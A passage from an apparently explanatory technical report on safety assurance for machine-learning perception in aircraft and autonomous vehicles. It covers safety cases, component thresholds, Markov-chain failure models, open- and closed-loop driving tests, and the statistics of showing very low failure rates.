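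The stage 5 score also needs careful interpretation, because the verification data deliberately include a larger share of difficult cases than real driving does. Suppose a detector misses 2 percent of signs in clear weather and 20 percent in fog. If half of the test pictures show fog, it misses 11 percent of the test signs. On roads with fog 1 percent of the time, it would miss about 2.2 percent. The test is good for finding weaknesses, but developers have to reweight its results to match real driving conditions before comparing them with an acceptable number of misses per 1,000 miles.

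### Rigour in place of a failure probability

In aviation, the severity of a possible failure determines the *development assurance level* of conventional software. Level A is for software whose failure could be catastrophic, B for hazardous failures, C for major failures, D for minor failures, and E for failures that don't affect safety. Engineers traditionally don't assign a failure probability to such software.

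A higher level requires more work, and people other than the author must do more of the checking. DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, sets 71 objectives at level A and 26 at level D. At level C, the tests must run every statement in the program. At level B they must also take each decision both ways, and at level A they must show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself.

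This approach has a good record. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, write that no modern aircraft accident has resulted from a failure to verify the system against its safety requirements. They trace the accidents to earlier steps, such as hazard analysis and writing the requirements. Before the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, the designers had not dealt with the failure of a single sensor. A disciplined process is therefore good at making software meet its specification, but it gives less protection against errors in the specification.

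The same two researchers explain how a disciplined process adds to test results in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024). If a system runs for n hours without failing and engineers know nothing else about it, it has about an even chance of running for another n hours without failing. If reviews of the design have already made them 95 percent confident that it contains no faults, they can expect about 10n more hours without a failure.

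Learned components lose most of this benefit. Nobody can be 95 percent confident that a pedestrian detector is free of faults when its test report lists 150 misses. The coverage rules don't help either, because a neural network repeats the same few lines of arithmetic for every picture, so a handful of pictures can run every statement without showing whether the network recognises a child in a raincoat. And nobody can trace the requirement "detect pedestrians" to particular numbers in a trained network, the way a programmer can trace a requirement to lines of code.

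Bloomfield and Rushby respond by relying less on the component. They would surround it with simpler guards that engineers can check by conventional means. *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025) describes this as "safe use of AI" rather than "safe AI". But they acknowledge that a guard often needs machine learning itself, for instance to detect other vehicles on a road. The developers then need an argument for that learned component too.

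### A target met and no reasonable improvement left

If nobody can show that a component is free of faults, its developers need another way to tell when they have done enough. They can split the top claim of the safety case in two. The first claim is that the component meets a numerical risk target with a stated level of statistical confidence. The second is that the remaining risk is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP, which means that the expense and effort of reducing it further would far outweigh the benefit.

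Both claims are needed because a component can satisfy one and fail the other. A sign recogniser that misreads one stop sign in 200 may be the best that anyone can build, but a car that relied on it alone would regularly ignore other drivers' right of way. Conversely, a camera system might meet its target even though its makers left out a cheap lens heater that would halve its misses in frost.

The split also clarifies which evidence supports which claim. For example, a driverless forklift may have to recognise when a person has given way to it. The target might be to detect this signal falsely in at most one in 1,000 cases where nobody gave it. Only a final test on fresh, representative cases can support the claim that the forklift meets this target. It would have to get about 3,000 such cases in a row right for 95 percent confidence, and about 9,200 for 99.99 percent. Results from the development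 phase can't support this claim, because the developers used them to choose the model, but they can support the ALARP claim, for which the developers record what each improvement achieved and stop when the gains level off.

However, gains can level off because the developers have run out of ideas. Trying more training settings won't reveal that a second camera would help. The ALARP claim therefore needs reviewers who know what other teams have achieved, but there is still little experience with learned components to draw on. The split also doesn't determine the risk target, which developers still have to base on a tolerable level of harm or a comparison with people.

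### Looking inside a landing model

A model that finds runways can score well on a test by relying on something that merely accompanies them in the test pictures, such as a simulator's colours. *Interpretability* research, which studies a model's internal calculations, might reveal this. EASA's guidance already calls for developers to monitor a model's internal representation of its situation. Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, tried to provide interpretability evidence for a network that locates the four corners of a runway.

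The researchers trained the network on LARD images from four sources, then broke its internal values down into 512 recurring patterns. They classed a pattern as "content" if it appeared about equally often in images from all four sources, as the edges of a runway should. They classed it as "style" if it was concentrated in some of the sources. A simulator's colours, for example, should appear in only one. To estimate how much the network relies on each pattern, they multiplied the pattern's activity by the weight the network's last layer gave it.

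Averaged over five training runs, content patterns accounted for 82 percent of this reliance, which the abstract calls "almost all". The figure gives a reviewer some reason to expect that the network will also work on pictures from a new source. A test on the four familiar sources cannot show this.

But content share is a poor indicator of accuracy. Valentin and colleagues trained another version without the general image training that the main version had received first. Its content share was 80 percent, and the difference from the main version was well within the variation between runs. Yet its average error was 7.4 pixels, compared with 4.4 for the main version. The researchers conclude that content share cannot explain the gap in test performance.

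The content label is also weaker than it sounds. The researchers set the dividing line at the median, so half of the patterns count as content regardless of what the network has learned. They point out that if all four sources showed only clear skies, a pattern that responded to clear skies would count as content. Nobody has worked out what share would be high enough for an aircraft.

The team also built a monitor that checks for 34 of the patterns before the system uses an estimate. It distinguished pictures containing the runway from pictures without any of its corners, with an AUROC of 0.96. This shows that the monitor can detect when the runway is missing, but not whether it can detect when the network has put a corner in the wrong place.

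### Doubts, circles and stopping points

Bloomfield and Rushby were among the first to propose structured safety cases, and they still recommend them. But their paper *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* calls complacency and confirmation bias the primary hazards of this kind of work. Engineers whose job is to argue that a detector is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. Hobbs (2015) reports in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* that researchers have shown it is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to write a safety case free of this bias.

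Bloomfield and Rushby's main remedy is to record doubts in the case. A *defeater* is a specific reason why a claim might be false, such as "the labellers overlooked dim figures at the roadside". Whoever writes the case must refute every defeater or openly accept it as a remaining risk. Somebody else can also write a counter-case, which argues that the system is unsafe. Recording doubts makes them hard to ignore, but somebody must first think of them.

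An argument can also be circular. The AMLAS template for stage 4 uses the developers' log to support the claim that the development process was appropriate. The log records what the developers did, so unless someone also explains why those steps were suitable, the argument amounts to saying that the process was appropriate because the team followed it.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, propose that each step of the argument be deductive, so that the lower claims, if true, guarantee the one above. This exposes gaps but doesn't rule out circular reasoning, because every statement follows from itself.

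Their approach to evidence is more useful here. They ask how much a result strengthens a reviewer's belief in the claim, and whether it would support the opposite claim just as well. A tidy log adds little because an unsafe component could have one too.

The same reasoning applies to test results. Suppose a reviewer thinks a detector has a 50 percent chance of being adequate, and that 95 percent of adequate detectors pass a certain test. If 60 percent of inadequate ones also pass, a pass raises the reviewer's confidence to only 61 percent. If just 5 percent of inadequate ones pass, it raises that confidence to 95 percent.

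It is harder to say when the evidence is enough. Bloomfield and Rushby's standard is that nobody can conceive of new information that would change the conclusion. A short program that sorts a list might meet this standard. For a pedestrian detector, anyone can imagine such information, for example that it fails to recognise someone in a carnival costume. In practice, the people writing a case would have to accept many such doubts as remaining risks, and somebody would have to decide how many are acceptable.

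Bloomfield and Rushby also say that current ways of evaluating AI, such as random tests and attempts to provoke failures, give "very low confidence". In their view, these methods lack a theory that connects what testers can measure with what they need to know.

Defenders of safety cases can fairly reply that every approach involves some judgement about what is enough, and that a written argument at least lets others challenge that judgement. The 5 percent limit in the contract-scoring pilot appears in a published safety case, so readers can see that it had no stated justification.

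### Do safety cases catch errors?

Researchers have rarely tested whether safety cases make systems safer. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins describe the evidence for the value of safety cases as poor, even though Habli and Hawkins helped to develop AMLAS. They found mainly interviews and accounts of single projects. They also mention a rival theory that engineers would do better to spend the effort on detailed standards for each industry.

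Practitioners interviewed for *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) said safety cases helped specialists from different fields communicate, but complained of poor tools and a shortage of experienced staff. Their opinions don't show whether the safety cases caught mistakes.

*Assessing the Usefulness of Assurance Cases* (Viger, Joyce and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to an answer. Four people spent about three months writing an assurance case for the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider from its own particle beams. They worked from public documents and recorded defeaters, or doubts about the case, as they went. The team considered 102 of these doubts relevant, and CERN's experts reviewed the list and confirmed that all 102 were. The public documents did not cover ten of them in any detail.

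The study shows that searching for doubts can reveal gaps in the documents for a mature system, but the ten doubts may not have been new to CERN, whose internal documents the team did not use. Viger and colleagues report finding 102 of the 108 relevant doubts, or 94 percent, but the 108 include only those that they or CERN's reviewers thought of. Three of the four writers work for a company that specialises in such cases. The system contains no machine learning.

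There was also no comparison with another method, so a fault tree or a good checklist might have revealed the same ten gaps. In a stronger experiment, researchers would plant known faults in the design documents of a system with a learned component. Some teams would look for the faults by writing a safety case, and others by different methods. Habli and colleagues doubt that managers would pay to do the same assurance work twice on a real project. But if four people can write a case for part of a particle collider in three months, researchers could probably run the experiment on something smaller, such as a pedestrian detector.

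## Do component scores predict what the system does?

Two pedestrian detectors can have the same miss rate even though one is far more dangerous. Suppose each misses 100 of the 1,000 people in a test, a miss rate of 10 percent. The first misses only people far enough away that the car still has time to detect them later. Half of the people the second misses are within braking distance, so the car could hit them.

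An acceptance threshold is useful only if meeting it makes the system behave acceptably. Engineers who divide up a harm budget assume that it does, and so would teams that degrade a component until simulated landings fail. The Swedish mammography trial didn't need this assumption because it counted cancers instead of scoring the program. Critics of thresholds argue that safety depends on how the parts of a system interact, so a score for one part cannot show that the system is safe.

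Researchers work out which errors matter by combining the component's errors with a model of the vehicle. Counting only the misses within braking distance is an improvement on counting them all, but it isn't enough, because that distance changes with speed and a miss in one image does no harm if the detector finds the person in the next.

### From a table of errors to a chance of failure

The calculation starts with test images for which researchers know the vehicle's true position. For each position, they count how often the component gives each possible estimate. They then work out how the controller would react to each estimate and where the vehicle would go. The result is a *Markov chain*, a model in which the probabilities for the next step depend only on the present state. The probability of moving from state s to state s′ is

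P(s → s′) = Σ P(estimate y | true state s), summed over every y that makes the controller move the vehicle from s to s′

In this hypothetical example, an aircraft can be in the centre of a taxiway, left or right of centre, or off the taxiway. If it leaves the taxiway, it stays off. The controller goes straight if the network's estimate is "centre" and otherwise steers one position towards where the estimate puts the centre. The table gives invented error rates for two networks.

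| True position | Estimate | Next position | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | Centre | Centre | 90% | 90% |
| Centre | Either side | To one side | 10% | 10% |
| To one side | Correct side | Centre | 90% | 90% |
| To one side | Centre | To one side | 8% | 2% |
| To one side | Opposite side | Off the taxiway | 2% | 8% |

An aircraft that starts in the centre has a 10 percent chance of being to one side after one step. With network A, 2 percent of those aircraft leave the taxiway at the next step, or 0.2 percent of all aircraft. With network B, 0.8 percent of all aircraft leave at that step. Over 20 steps, the chance of leaving the taxiway is 3.7 percent with A and 13.3 percent with B, although both networks are right 90 percent of the time in every position.

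The chain also shows that the error to limit is mistaking one side for the other. If accuracy stays at 90 percent, the network must make that error less than about 0.5 percent of the time to keep the 20-step risk below 1 percent. But like the runway-sign calculation, the chain draws a new error at each step, so it can understate the risk if the network repeats its mistakes.

### What three models guarantee

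*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to TaxiNet, a network that estimates an aircraft's heading and distance from the centreline in an experimental Boeing taxiing system. The chain has 15 states, one for each combination of distance and heading, plus a failure state for aircraft that are more than 8 metres or 35 degrees off.

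TaxiNet gets the heading right in 91 percent of bright images but only 54 percent of dark ones, so the researchers built a chain for each condition and joined the two chains in sequence. The table gives the worst-case chance of failure over 40 steps for an aircraft that is at least 90 percent likely to start centred and straight.

| Light | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 3.0% |
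| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark throughout | 55.1% |
| One chain built from all images together | 30.7% |

A developer who used only the combined chain would overestimate the risk in bright light tenfold and underestimate the risk in the dark by almost half. The researchers can still calculate an upper bound on the risk without knowing the order of light and dark periods, but the bound reaches 67 percent after three periods of 20 steps.

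The chance of failure also depends on the route. In a simplified model of a small racing car, the worst-case chance of failure was 33.8 percent for four left turns, 6.9 percent for four right turns and zero for four straights. The controller handles every track safely when it has perfect information, so these failures come from perception errors.

Watson and colleagues assume that the probability of each estimate depends only on the lighting and the aircraft's approximate position. They advise caution about the high failure rates because the models are very simplified, and they report no comparison with real test runs.

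Error rates measured on a limited number of images are also uncertain. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) therefore replace each probability with a confidence interval and run the software with the worst values inside the intervals. They can then guarantee, with 95 percent confidence for example, that the chance of a safe run is at least a stated figure. They also use data from a new environment to estimate how likely the intervals are to still hold there.

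In one of their tests, a simulated agent had to reach a target without hitting a barrier, using noisy estimates of the target's position. The guaranteed minimum success rate under the model was 58 percent, and the agent succeeded in every run. When the researchers added a large constant error to the estimates, the success rate fell to between 2.5 and 50 percent, and the method gave zero confidence that the guarantee still applied. They excluded smaller constant errors because they could not classify them conclusively, so the results don't show how well the method handles borderline cases.

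The agent's guaranteed chance of success also depends on how finely the model divides up space. It was 4 percent with squares 1 unit wide and 70 percent with squares 0.75 units wide. A developer who relied on the coarser model would have rejected an agent that never failed in the unshifted tests.

*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) sets limits on the size of the errors instead of estimating their probabilities. Errors are larger in some places than in others, so the researchers divide the vehicle's possible positions into regions, each with its own limit. They use recorded runs to choose limits that the errors in a new run will all stay within, with at least 95 percent probability. Software then calculates every position the vehicle could reach if the errors stay within those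 limits.

They tried this on a simulated car that must climb a hill and estimates its position from blurred images. With seven regions, perception errors stayed within the limits in 95.2 percent of 2,000 new runs. This result confirms the error limits but does not measure how often the car arrived safely. The calculated range of positions was 21 percent smaller than the best result from a method whose limits varied with time, but the calculation took 256 hours instead of 48. The guarantee depends on engineers knowing the car's dynamics and controller, and on new runs resembling the recorded ones.

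Limits that vary by region would suit the pedestrian detectors, since a requirement could be strict within braking distance and looser beyond it.

### One severe error in five

*MTBF Model for AVs* (Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022) uses a simpler calculation for highway driving. It multiplies the rate of severe perception errors by the share of time in which such an error would cause a crash. A severe error makes the planning software treat a dangerous situation as safe, and could lead to a collision with serious or fatal injuries. In the highway example, a situation counts as dangerous if the vehicle ahead is slowing down or the car could reach it within 5 seconds. The researchers estimated how common such situations are from drone recordings of German highways.

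| Speed | Share of driving time | Share of that time in danger | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80–100 km/h | 23.4% | 30.8% | 7.2% |
| 100–130 km/h | 64.0% | 17.6% | 11.3% |
| 130–180 km/h | 12.6% | 11.5% | 1.4% |
| Total | 100% | | 19.9% |

In the model, 19.9 percent of severe errors therefore become crashes. (The paper also gives the total as 0.176, but its required error rates match 0.199.) Dividing a tolerable crash rate by 0.199 gives the maximum error rate for a perception system. A limit of one severe crash in a million hours allows about five severe errors in that time. Human drivers on German highways have about one severe crash in 130,000 hours, so matching them would allow one severe error in about 26,000 hours.

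The calculation assumes that severe errors are equally common at all speeds. A faster car has to detect objects from farther away, where it is more likely to miss them, but Oboril and colleagues consider the assumption reasonable as long as the sensor's range exceeds the required safety distance. Even if severe errors were three times as common above 130 km/h, the crash rate would rise by only 15 percent, because cars spend little time at those speeds.

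More importantly, the model gives errors the same probability in safe and dangerous situations. If spray from the vehicle ahead made errors five times as likely in dangerous situations, 55 percent of severe errors would cause crashes.

The estimated crash rate also depends on what counts as one error. In 1.4 hours of recordings, a laser-based research detector made three severe errors lasting 17 frames in total. Oboril and colleagues count every frame as a separate error, which gives an estimate of one severe crash about every 25 minutes. Counting three errors instead gives one severe crash every 2.3 hours. The researchers acknowledge the problem and plan to account for how long errors last.

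### Scores that give more weight to dangerous errors

If a detector places a truck 11 metres away when it is really 10, the car may brake too late. An estimate of 9 metres is wrong by the same amount but safer. Liao, Cheng and colleagues use a score that distinguishes these errors in *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026). It is based on whether the predicted box covers the whole object as viewed from the car and whether the box's near side is no farther away than the object's. They average this score with a standard detection score.

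In an earlier study, the team compared detectors' scores with the collision rates of a simulated car using each detector. The correlation was 0.70 for mean average precision and 0.93 for the new combined score. The team designed the combined score itself, and the correlation might be lower in a different simulated car.

This is good evidence that component scores can predict system behaviour, and that the choice of score matters a lot. But like any ranking, it doesn't provide an acceptance threshold. *EPSM* (2025) proposes another safety score, for object and lane detection together, and acknowledges that the score cannot guarantee a vehicle's safety.

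### When every part meets its specification

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, is the best-known defender of the view that safety is a property of the whole system, and that accidents can happen even if every component meets its specification. Suppose a detector correctly reports the distance from the camera to a pedestrian, but the braking software expects the distance from the front bumper, which is 2 metres further forward. Each part passes its own tests, but the car stops 2 metres closer to the pedestrian than it should.

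Including the controller and the vehicle in the model partly meets this objection, but the model still covers only the interactions that somebody thought to include. Innes and Ramamoorthy (2022), in *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling of Perception Error Models*, simulated a car travelling at 70 km/h, 15 metres behind another that brakes suddenly. They imitated the errors of a camera-based detector and assumed that nothing else was random, so the brakes always worked. Ten thousand ordinary simulations produced no crash. They then made errors artificially common, corrected for this afterwards, and estimated the probability of a crash at 5 × 10⁻¹⁵. Real brakes surely fail more often than that, and once the estimated risk from a component is this low, the risks outside the model matter far more.

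A component's safety also depends on the software that uses its output, as the tests with three steering methods showed. Azran and Keren (2026), in *Robust Task-Aware State Estimation from Pretrained Perception*, give the example of a kitchen robot whose vision model is 60 percent sure that the top shelf is clear and 95 percent sure about the bottom one. A planner that treats the most likely answer as fact may put the milk on the top shelf and knock over a hidden jar. One that considers several likely possibilities would choose the bottom shelf. In their experiments, planning this way made plans safer and more successful.

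On the whole-system view, then, a threshold is like a requirement from a challenge problem in that it holds for only one design, and it covers only the risks included in the model. A threshold is still useful, because a detector that misses people within braking distance is dangerous in any car that has no other way of detecting them.

*End-to-end* driving models turn sensor data into a planned path, and developers train all the parts together, so there may be no separate perception component to specify. Many of these models still detect objects as an intermediate step. Liao and colleagues changed how one of them, SparseDrive, learns to detect objects, giving more weight to the parts of an object nearest the car. The collision rate fell by almost 30 percent. Perception still mattered, but the experiment doesn't show how accurate the detections have to be, because other parts of the model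 adapt to them during training.

If a model produces only a path, engineers can treat the whole model as the component and score its paths.

### Recorded roads and simulated roads

An *open-loop* test scores a model's planned path on a recorded drive, so the model's choices have no effect on what happens next. In a *closed-loop* test, a simulator carries out the plan, and the model has to continue from the resulting situation.

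Suppose a model drifts 20 centimetres to the right every second. In an open-loop test, each new image comes from the human driver's path, so the drift never builds up. In a closed-loop test, the car is a metre off course after five seconds. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, says that open-loop tests cannot measure how a model interacts with other road users or recovers from mistakes. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that open-loop tests can also penalise good driving, because a safe path may differ from the one the human driver took.

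Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, collected published results for models that had taken both open-loop and closed-loop tests. For seven models, they compared the average distance between the planned path and the human driver's path with a closed-loop driving score. They report a rank correlation of −0.36, which is not statistically significant. A useful metric would have a correlation near −1, because smaller errors should go with better driving. The seven pairs of results in the paper give a weaker correlation than the reported one, about −0.14. Among models that had not learned from an expert system's internal features, the one with the smallest path error had the second-worst driving score.

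A newer open-loop score, from the NAVSIM benchmark, predicted the closed-loop score much better. It combines collisions, staying on the road, safety margins, comfort and progress along the route. Across eight models, its rank correlation with the closed-loop score was 0.90, and the two scores ordered only 3 of the 28 pairs of models differently. But eight models are a small sample, and the same model's closed-loop score can vary by about 5 points between runs.

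The collision part of the NAVSIM score had a correlation of only 0.45 with the closed-loop score, compared with 0.83 for progress. This is weaker evidence against collision scores than it appears, because all eight models scored between 97.8 and 99.5 percent on avoiding collisions, which leaves little variation to explain. The closed-loop score also penalises slow driving. The SafeDrive model had the best collision score but came fifth in closed-loop driving, which Wang and colleagues attribute to excessive caution. A correlation with closed-loop collisions would be more relevant to safety, but they don't report one.

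*DriveE2E* (2025) measured both path error and driving performance for five models. The model with the largest path error also drove worst, but VAD had the smallest error and UniAD drove best. In the results that Wang and colleagues collected, UniAD had the smaller path error and VAD the slightly better driving score. The two sets of results differ on which of these two models follows human paths more closely, but in both, that model drove worse than the other.

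Open-loop scores may work better for comparing versions of one model. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), the robotaxi company Waymo reports that open-loop errors and closed-loop failures fell along similar curves as it trained a series of models with increasing amounts of computation. A developer may therefore be able to use an open-loop score to check whether a larger version is likely to drive better, but a buyer comparing products from different companies has much less reason to trust the score.

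### An experiment with matched detectors

None of these studies tests an acceptance threshold directly. Researchers could test one by building 20 pairs of pedestrian detectors. Both detectors in a pair would have the same miss rate, but one would miss mostly distant people and the other mostly people within braking distance. Miss rates would differ between pairs, and only some detectors would repeat their errors from image to image. The researchers would install every detector in three driving systems with different planners and brakes, including one with a second sensor.

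Before any test drive, researchers would set a tolerable limit, such as one collision in 1,000 encounters with a pedestrian. They would then use one driving system to derive a maximum miss rate, a maximum safety-weighted score, and a predicted collision rate from a Markov chain. They would have to use each method to decide in advance which of the 120 combinations of detector and driving system were acceptable.

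With 10,000 simulated encounters per combination, a system at the limit would have about 10 collisions, and one three times as dangerous would have about 30. The whole experiment would need 1.2 million encounters. The researchers would also have to repeat some of these encounters on a test track with real cameras and dummies, because an error in the simulator could affect both the predictions and the results.

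The important result would be the number of unsafe combinations each method accepted. If the safety-weighted score accepted almost none in any of the three driving systems, developers could reasonably use one threshold for similar cars. If the score worked only in the system used to derive it, they would need a new threshold for each design. If the Markov chain also failed, even after the researchers rebuilt it for each driving system, developers would have to test every complete system.

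## Can the required level be shown before use, and does it last?

Testing every complete system is practical if the tolerable rate is one collision in 1,000 encounters, but not if it is one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. The amount of testing needed depends mainly on how rare the failure has to be, and a short calculation gives the minimum.

### Three divided by the number of trials

Suppose a component fails with probability p in each trial, independently of the other trials. The chance that it gets through n trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers who want 95 percent confidence rule out every p for which a clean run would have a chance below 5 percent. The largest p that remains satisfies

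(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. A thousand trials without a failure therefore support the claim that the component fails in at most about 0.3 percent of cases. The 95 percent confidence means that a component with a higher failure rate than this limit would pass the test less than one time in 20.

| Required level | Trials needed, all without failure |
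|---|---|
| A miss rate of 0.1 per image | 29 images |
| 2 missed signs in 10,000 taxi operations | about 15,000 operations |
| 1 failure in a billion flight hours | about 3 billion hours, or some 342,000 years |

These are the smallest tests that could work, and good components often fail them. A network with a true miss rate of 0.01, ten times better than the first requirement, would miss at least one of 29 images in about a quarter of such tests. After one failure, the testers need 4.7/p trials in total instead of 3/p, and after two they need 6.3/p. Pai's test of the same miss rate uses 26,393 images because it has to measure the rate closely. The trials must also be independent, so 29 consecutive frames of one sign count as little more than one trial.

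### A small test and a large assumption

The first two levels in the table are for the same aircraft braking system. The figure of 0.1 per image is easy to test because the derivation assumes that errors on successive images are independent, which is how a rate of one miss in ten images can meet a limit of one missed sign in 5,000. Testing 15,000 whole taxi operations avoids this assumption but still relies on the pilot, whose lookout is the reason the allowed failure rate is so high.

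The same thing happens whenever designers divide a strict limit among several parts. Suppose a function is allowed to fail once in a billion hours, and it fails only if two separate channels both fail. If each channel fails once in about 32,000 hours, independently of the other, the pair meets the limit. Each channel then needs only 95,000 hours of testing without a failure, which 100 aircraft could complete in 40 days of continuous flight. But testing the channels separately provides no evidence that they fail independently. Testing them together, without assuming independence, would take 3 billion hours.

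### The case against testing for one in a billion

Two papers from 1993 made this a standard argument in software engineering. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers how engineers might show that software has such a low failure rate. Direct testing takes too long. Engineers could extrapolate from how the failure rate falls as programmers remove faults, but they would have to extrapolate far beyond anything they have observed. They could also run several versions of a program, written by separate teams, and combine their outputs by vote. But experiments had found that separate teams make some of the same mistakes, and measuring how often the versions fail together takes as long as testing the whole system.

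Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion from the rule that n hours without failure give only even odds of another n hours without failure. They then considered whether other evidence could make up for the limits of testing, such as a careful development process, experience with similar programs and mathematical proof. In their view, all of it helps, but not enough to justify a figure near one in a billion.

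The argument in both papers is about what anyone can know before the software is used. Neither paper shows that software cannot be this reliable. Airliner software may well be, judging by its record, but that record comes from flights that carried passengers.

Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the arithmetic to automated cars in *Driving to Safety*. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so by the 3/n rule, automated cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they are at least as safe. A hundred test cars driven nonstop at 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Showing that automated cars are slightly safer than human drivers, rather than no worse, would take billions of miles.

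### Two networks that fail together

Designers often hope that redundancy will reduce the testing needed. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic calculated how much it could save in Germany in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021). One person died on German roads for every 250 million kilometres driven in 2019. In the paper's most favourable case, people want the machine to be ten times safer than human drivers, and perception may use up half of the remaining risk. The tolerable rate is then one fatal perception failure in 5 billion kilometres, and showing that a system meets it takes 15 billion kilometres without such a failure. With one labelled image every 10 metres, the test needs 1.5 trillion images, and labelling them at the German minimum wage would cost about €1.16 trillion, a third of the country's annual output.

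Suppose the car has two networks and fails only when both do. If their failures are independent, each network can be allowed to fail once in about 71,000 kilometres. Testing both to that level takes 52.2 million images, which is a lot of work but no longer unreasonable.

With a correlation ρ between the failures, the pair fails at a rate of roughly

ρp + p²

where p is the failure rate of each network. Even if ρ is only 0.01, the first term is far larger than the second, and each network may fail only once in 50 million kilometres. The test then needs 36.9 billion images, about 700 times as many as with independent failures.

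Real correlations may be much higher. Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten letters or simple photographs, and measured correlations between 0.57 and 0.74. Giving the two networks different designs had almost no effect. Training them on separate images lowered the correlation for letters from 0.71 to 0.58. Penalising shared errors during training could bring the average correlation down to zero, but it made the networks less accurate. Networks given views of a three-dimensional digit from different sides, as a stand-in for different sensors, came closer to independence but still fell well short of it.

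At a correlation of 0.57, the formula implies that testing the two networks separately would take about 1.4 times as many images as testing the pair together. A camera and a radar should have less in common than two networks reading the same letters, so these experiments don't settle how much redundancy helps in a car. But a company that claims a low correlation has to show it, which Gottschalk and colleagues calculate takes about as many images as testing the whole system directly. Butler and Finelli had found the same obstacle with programs written by separate teams.

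### Counting the inputs that real use will bring

Testers can also try to get more out of each test case. An *operational profile* is a description of how often each kind of input will arise in use. A failure in a common situation then counts for more than one in a rare situation, and no effort goes into inputs that will never occur. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, combine such a profile with tests of how a classifier reacts to small changes in its input. Their method has four steps:

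1. Divide all possible inputs into cells, each so small that everything inside it should have the same correct label.
2. Estimate from operational data how probable it is that the next input falls in each cell.
3. Try random inputs within each cell and record the share that the classifier gets wrong.
4. Multiply the two figures for each cell and add up the results.

The sum is the probability that the classifier gets the next input wrong:

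λ = Σ Opᵢ × λᵢ

where Opᵢ is the probability of cell i and λᵢ is the error rate inside it. The method also carries the uncertainty of both estimates through to an upper limit on λ.

The running example is a set of labelled points on a square, which could stand for red and green traffic lights. The closest two points with different labels are 0.004013 apart, so the researchers divided the square into 62,500 cells, each 0.004 wide. The average error rate over all cells was 0.30 percent. Weighted by the operational profile, it rose to 0.49 percent, because most errors happen at the border between the two classes and inputs often fall there.

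However, the classifier got 1.8 percent of ordinary test points wrong, nearly four times the estimate and far above its upper limit of 0.49 percent. Dong and colleagues attribute the gap to the classifier's robustness, meaning that small changes to an input rarely alter its answer. But if the test points represent real use, their error rate is a direct estimate of λ, and the two figures should agree. One possible cause of the gap is how the method labels cells that contain no data. It takes a vote among the classifier's own answers, so a cell where the classifier is consistently wrong counts as one where it is right. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that this approach fails if the model performs very badly in some regions, and suggest paying people to label such cells.

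Photographs have far too many possible cells to test, so the researchers compressed each picture into a few numbers (8 for an underwater robot's camera), estimated the profile from those, and tested a random sample of cells. Even at this scale, estimating the profile requires no labels, so a company can collect the data by recording what its cameras see. The profile mainly makes the estimate more relevant, and a very large test is still needed if the required failure rate is very low.

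### Giving credit for what engineers already believe

Before testing begins, a team may already have evidence about reliability from reviewing the design, testing earlier versions and watching similar products in service. Bayesian statistics lets the team combine this evidence with the test results, but an ordinary analysis requires a probability for every possible failure rate, and few engineers could defend all of those. *Conservative Bayesian inference* requires only one statement of belief about the failure rate and uses the worst case for everything that statement leaves open.

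Take the budget of 2 missed signs in 10,000 taxi operations. Suppose reviewers are 80 percent confident, before the test, that the component misses no more than one sign in 100,000. The least favourable assumption places this 80 percent exactly at one in 100,000. It places the other 20 percent just above the budget, where a component is unacceptable but has the best chance of passing anyway. After n operations without a miss, the confidence that the component meets the budget is at least

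θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ]

where θ is 0.8, ε is 0.00001 and b is 0.0002. The confidence reaches 95 percent after about 8,200 operations, compared with 15,000 under the plain rule.

| Confidence before the test | Clean operations needed for 95 percent |
|---|---|
| 50% | 15,500 |
| 80% | 8,200 |
| 90% | 3,900 |
| 95% | none |

The method is dangerous because reviewers who begin with 95 percent confidence, as in the last row, need no test, so the whole case depends on their opinion. The method also does little to make the strictest limits testable. If reviewers were 90 percent confident that a system fails no more than once in 10 billion hours, they would still need 830 million hours without a failure to be 95 percent confident that it fails no more than once in a billion hours.

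Dong and colleagues note that the necessary prior knowledge is hard to gather for machine learning, and they offer their cell-by-cell estimates partly as a source of it. But an estimate well below the ordinary test error is a weak basis for a prior belief.

### 271 million miles without a driver

Robotaxis now provide evidence on a question that Kalra and Paddock could address only by calculation. Waymo's *Safety Impact* covers 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver up to June 2026 in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The company compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The 95 percent intervals below are calculated from the numbers of crashes and treat the human rates as exact.

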